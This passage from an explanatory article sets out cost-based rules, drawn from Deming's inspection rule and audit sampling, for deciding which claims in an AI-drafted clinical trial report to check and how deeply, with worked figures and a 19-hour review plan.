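| The model of a blood pressure monitor | 1% | $50 | $0.35 | $10 |

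The sentence about dropouts is worth checking even if it takes an hour, but the number of sites isn't worth checking even if it takes only six minutes. Checking a claim with a 1% chance of being wrong is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $1,400.

The same rule can decide whether to check a claim twice. After one check, the dose still has about a 0.15% chance of being wrong. If a second reader caught 70% of the remaining errors, another check would save an expected $1,050, which is 300 times the saving from the first check of the number of sites. Shared blind spots would reduce the saving from the second check, but it would have to fall by 99% before the check cost more than it saved. Companies that have every claim checked once would probably save more by checking claims like the dose twice and skipping claims like the number of sites.

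Published versions of the rule differ mainly in what they assume about the reviewer. The standard form, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses for AI answers, recommends review whenever p is greater than c/L. This assumes that review always prevents the loss. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for reviewers' mistakes. In its version, the chance that an item is correct must be less than

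1 − r_H − c/L

where r_H is the chance that the item is wrong after review. Reviewers can introduce errors as well as miss them, and this version covers both. If reviewers leave 0.5% of routine claims wrong whatever the state of the draft, and the draft has only 0.4% wrong to begin with, review makes it slightly worse. The same analysis shows that a single confidence threshold for all items is generally not the best policy, because the costs and the reviewer's effectiveness vary.

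Because the formula includes s, it also shows that the riskiest claims aren't always the best ones to check. A reviewer may be unable to settle a doubtful interpretation but able to correct a miscopied number in two minutes. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) tested this in a pilot with 200 items and enough capacity to review a fifth of them. Ranking the items by what review could achieve, rather than by risk alone, reduced the overall exposure to wrong answers only from 0.64 to 0.63. So the refinement may not help much until a company has good estimates of the risks.

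Putting a price on an injury is uncomfortable, and the probabilities are guesses until somebody measures them. Precision hardly matters for doses and deaths, because the expected saving in the table is 350 times the cost of the check. It also matters little for claims near the break-even point, because wrongly checking or wrongly skipping one costs little.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories reached a similar rule decades ago. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who influenced Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, argued that a factory should often inspect either every incoming part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule from his book *Out of the Crisis*. If inspecting a part costs k₁, and repairing a finished product that contains a defective one costs k₂, the factory should inspect everything when

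share of parts that are defective > k₁ / k₂

and nothing when the share is lower. In one of the examples, a television maker tested every circuit for $0.30, although only 15 in 100,000 were defective and a repair cost $30. The break-even rate was 1%, so the tests wasted nearly $18 on each television. In another, a department store paid $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. With one transaction in a thousand wrong, it was cheaper to check them all.

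This formula applies when checks catch every error and all claims have the same p and L. In that case, if one claim is worth checking, all of them are. Because claims actually differ, the rule applies to each grade separately. It favours checking all the critical claims and, if the error rate among routine claims is low enough, none of the routine ones.

Deming's rule also assumes that a final test will catch any defective part that gets into a product. A document has no such test, so the equivalent of k₂ is the harm done when a reader relies on the error, which can be far greater than the cost of a repair.

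Checking 60 of the 360 routine claims is meant to show which side of the break-even rate the draft is on, and so whether to check all the rest or none of them. A sample of that size has only a one in six chance of including any particular error, so it is a poor way to remove errors. Christensen and Huzurbazar (2021), in *Industrial Statistics*, think Deming would have accepted sampling to decide what to do with a whole shipment, but would then have either inspected every part or stopped inspecting. SPC for Excel adds that a factory with no routine inspection must still inspect enough to know that the supplier's process is stable.

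For routine claims where an error costs $500, the break-even rate is

10 / (0.7 × 500) = 2.9%

or about 10 errors among the 360. If the reviewer finds one error in a sample of 60 and notices 70% of errors, the estimated rate is 1 / (60 × 0.7), or 2.4%, which is just below break-even. Two errors give 4.8%, which is well above it, so the reviewer should check the rest.

Christensen and Huzurbazar criticize sampling done only to count defects, because a count doesn't show how to fix the process. They are partly right. A company that finds the same mistake in every sample should change the prompt or template instead of continuing to pay people to correct it. But a company that rents its model can't fix everything about it, and needs the count to decide how much to check.

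Partial checking can also make sense when the checker has some idea where the errors are. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer allowed to look up only one line of a draft chose the line that contained an error 32% of the time, about twice the 15% expected from a random choice, so its first lookup was worth more than an average one. A reviewer like that could reasonably stop once it had checked the most suspicious claims and another check was no longer worth the effort.

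### A plan for the 400 claims

The plan below assumes that the company has already checked several reports from the same tool in full, so it has some idea of the usual error rate. The graders put the sentence about dropouts in the top grade, so the document has 41 critical claims and 359 others.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| List what the report must contain, then search the draft for each item | 3 |
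| Two people separately check the 41 critical claims | 8 |
| One person checks 60 of the other 359, chosen at random | 6 |
| Plant errors, remove them and settle disagreements | 2 |

The total is 19 hours. Checking all of the most important items and a sample of the rest is established practice elsewhere. SCDM recommends it for trial data, and under the PCAOB standard, auditors are to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling.

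The search for omissions comes first because the reviewer should list what the draft needs to cover before seeing it. The list includes every death and serious adverse event in the statistical tables, each endpoint in the protocol, and known weaknesses in how staff ran the trial. Auditors also work from source records to find omissions. The standard suggests, for example, starting from shipping documents to find sales that a company never recorded. For less important content, the reviewer can pick 20 rows at random from the tables and check whether the draft deals with each one properly.

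Both readers of the critical claims work from the tables, with the draft's numbers blanked out where possible. Suppose each reader catches 70% of errors and, because they miss some of the same ones, together they catch 80%. If all five consequential errors are in the top grade, the two readers catch four on average. One person reading the whole draft and catching 70% of errors would find 3.5 on average, in 40 hours. The plan beats this full reading only if the grading is good. If the graders had overlooked the sentence about dropouts, the plan would catch only about 3.3 errors, including the small chance that the random sample picked up the fifth.

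It also leaves an average of one consequential error in the report. If that is unacceptable, the company could use ordinary software to fill in the doses, or assign more readers to the critical claims. Spending the remaining hours on routine claims would do little to reduce that average.

Planting six errors in each report, at least two of them omissions, would be enough to give a rough estimate of reviewers' sensitivity. If reviewers caught 42 of the 60 errors planted across ten reports, their sensitivity would probably be between 57% and 81%.

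People catch far fewer planted errors when the errors are subtle. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers put errors into some AI ratings of teaching videos, and experts checking the ratings caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that almost every AI system it tested also caught more of the blatant errors planted in scientific papers than the subtle ones.

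An error should count as caught only if the reviewer corrects it, because a wrong dose that the reviewer doubts but leaves in the report still reaches its readers. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with the AI's rating on 44% of the planted errors overall, but they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%).

The company can also run software, preferably several different models, over the 299 claims that nobody reads. When Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, the best single system caught 71, but all the systems together caught 93. He didn't measure false alarms, so the company would be wise to test the software on an old report before promising to follow up every flag.

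The rule for widening the check can have two stages:

1. If the sample of 60 has no errors, stop.
2. If it has one, look for the cause, check the other claims that share it, and draw another 60 at random.
3. If the random samples have two or more errors between them, check all the remaining claims.

If the routine claims contain only two errors, this rule leads to a full check about 8% of the time, compared with 31% for a rule that requires a full check after one error. If they contain 18 errors, this rule leads to a full check about 96% of the time, compared with 83% for a rule that requires one only after two errors in the first sample. These figures assume that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer has a 70% chance of noticing each error, the 96% figure falls to a little under 90%.

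A simulation based on real trial data suggests that widening removes more errors than checking the same share of entries at random. In the simulation, reported in *Efficient Source Data Verification Using Statistical Acceptance Sampling* (van den Bor, Oosterman and colleagues, 2016), monitors verified samples and moved to full inspection when a sample had too many errors. On average this cut the share of wrong entries from 5.6% to 2.3%, a reduction of 59%, while monitors inspected only 40.5% of the entries. Inspecting the same share at random would have removed about 40% of the errors. Widening did better because errors were concentrated in some parts of the data, and samples from those parts triggered full inspection more often. If a draft's errors are scattered evenly, widening will remove no more of them per hour than random checking.

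For later reports, the company can adapt a method that *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposed for trial databases, where a second person traditionally retyped every form. The method replaces the full second entry with a continuous sampling plan. In the basic version, the checker examines every item until a set number in a row are correct, then examines only a fraction of them, and returns to examining every item after finding an error. For routine claims, the company could check every claim until 300 in a row are correct, which by the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1%, and then check one in six. When the supplier changes the model, the checker restarts the count from zero.
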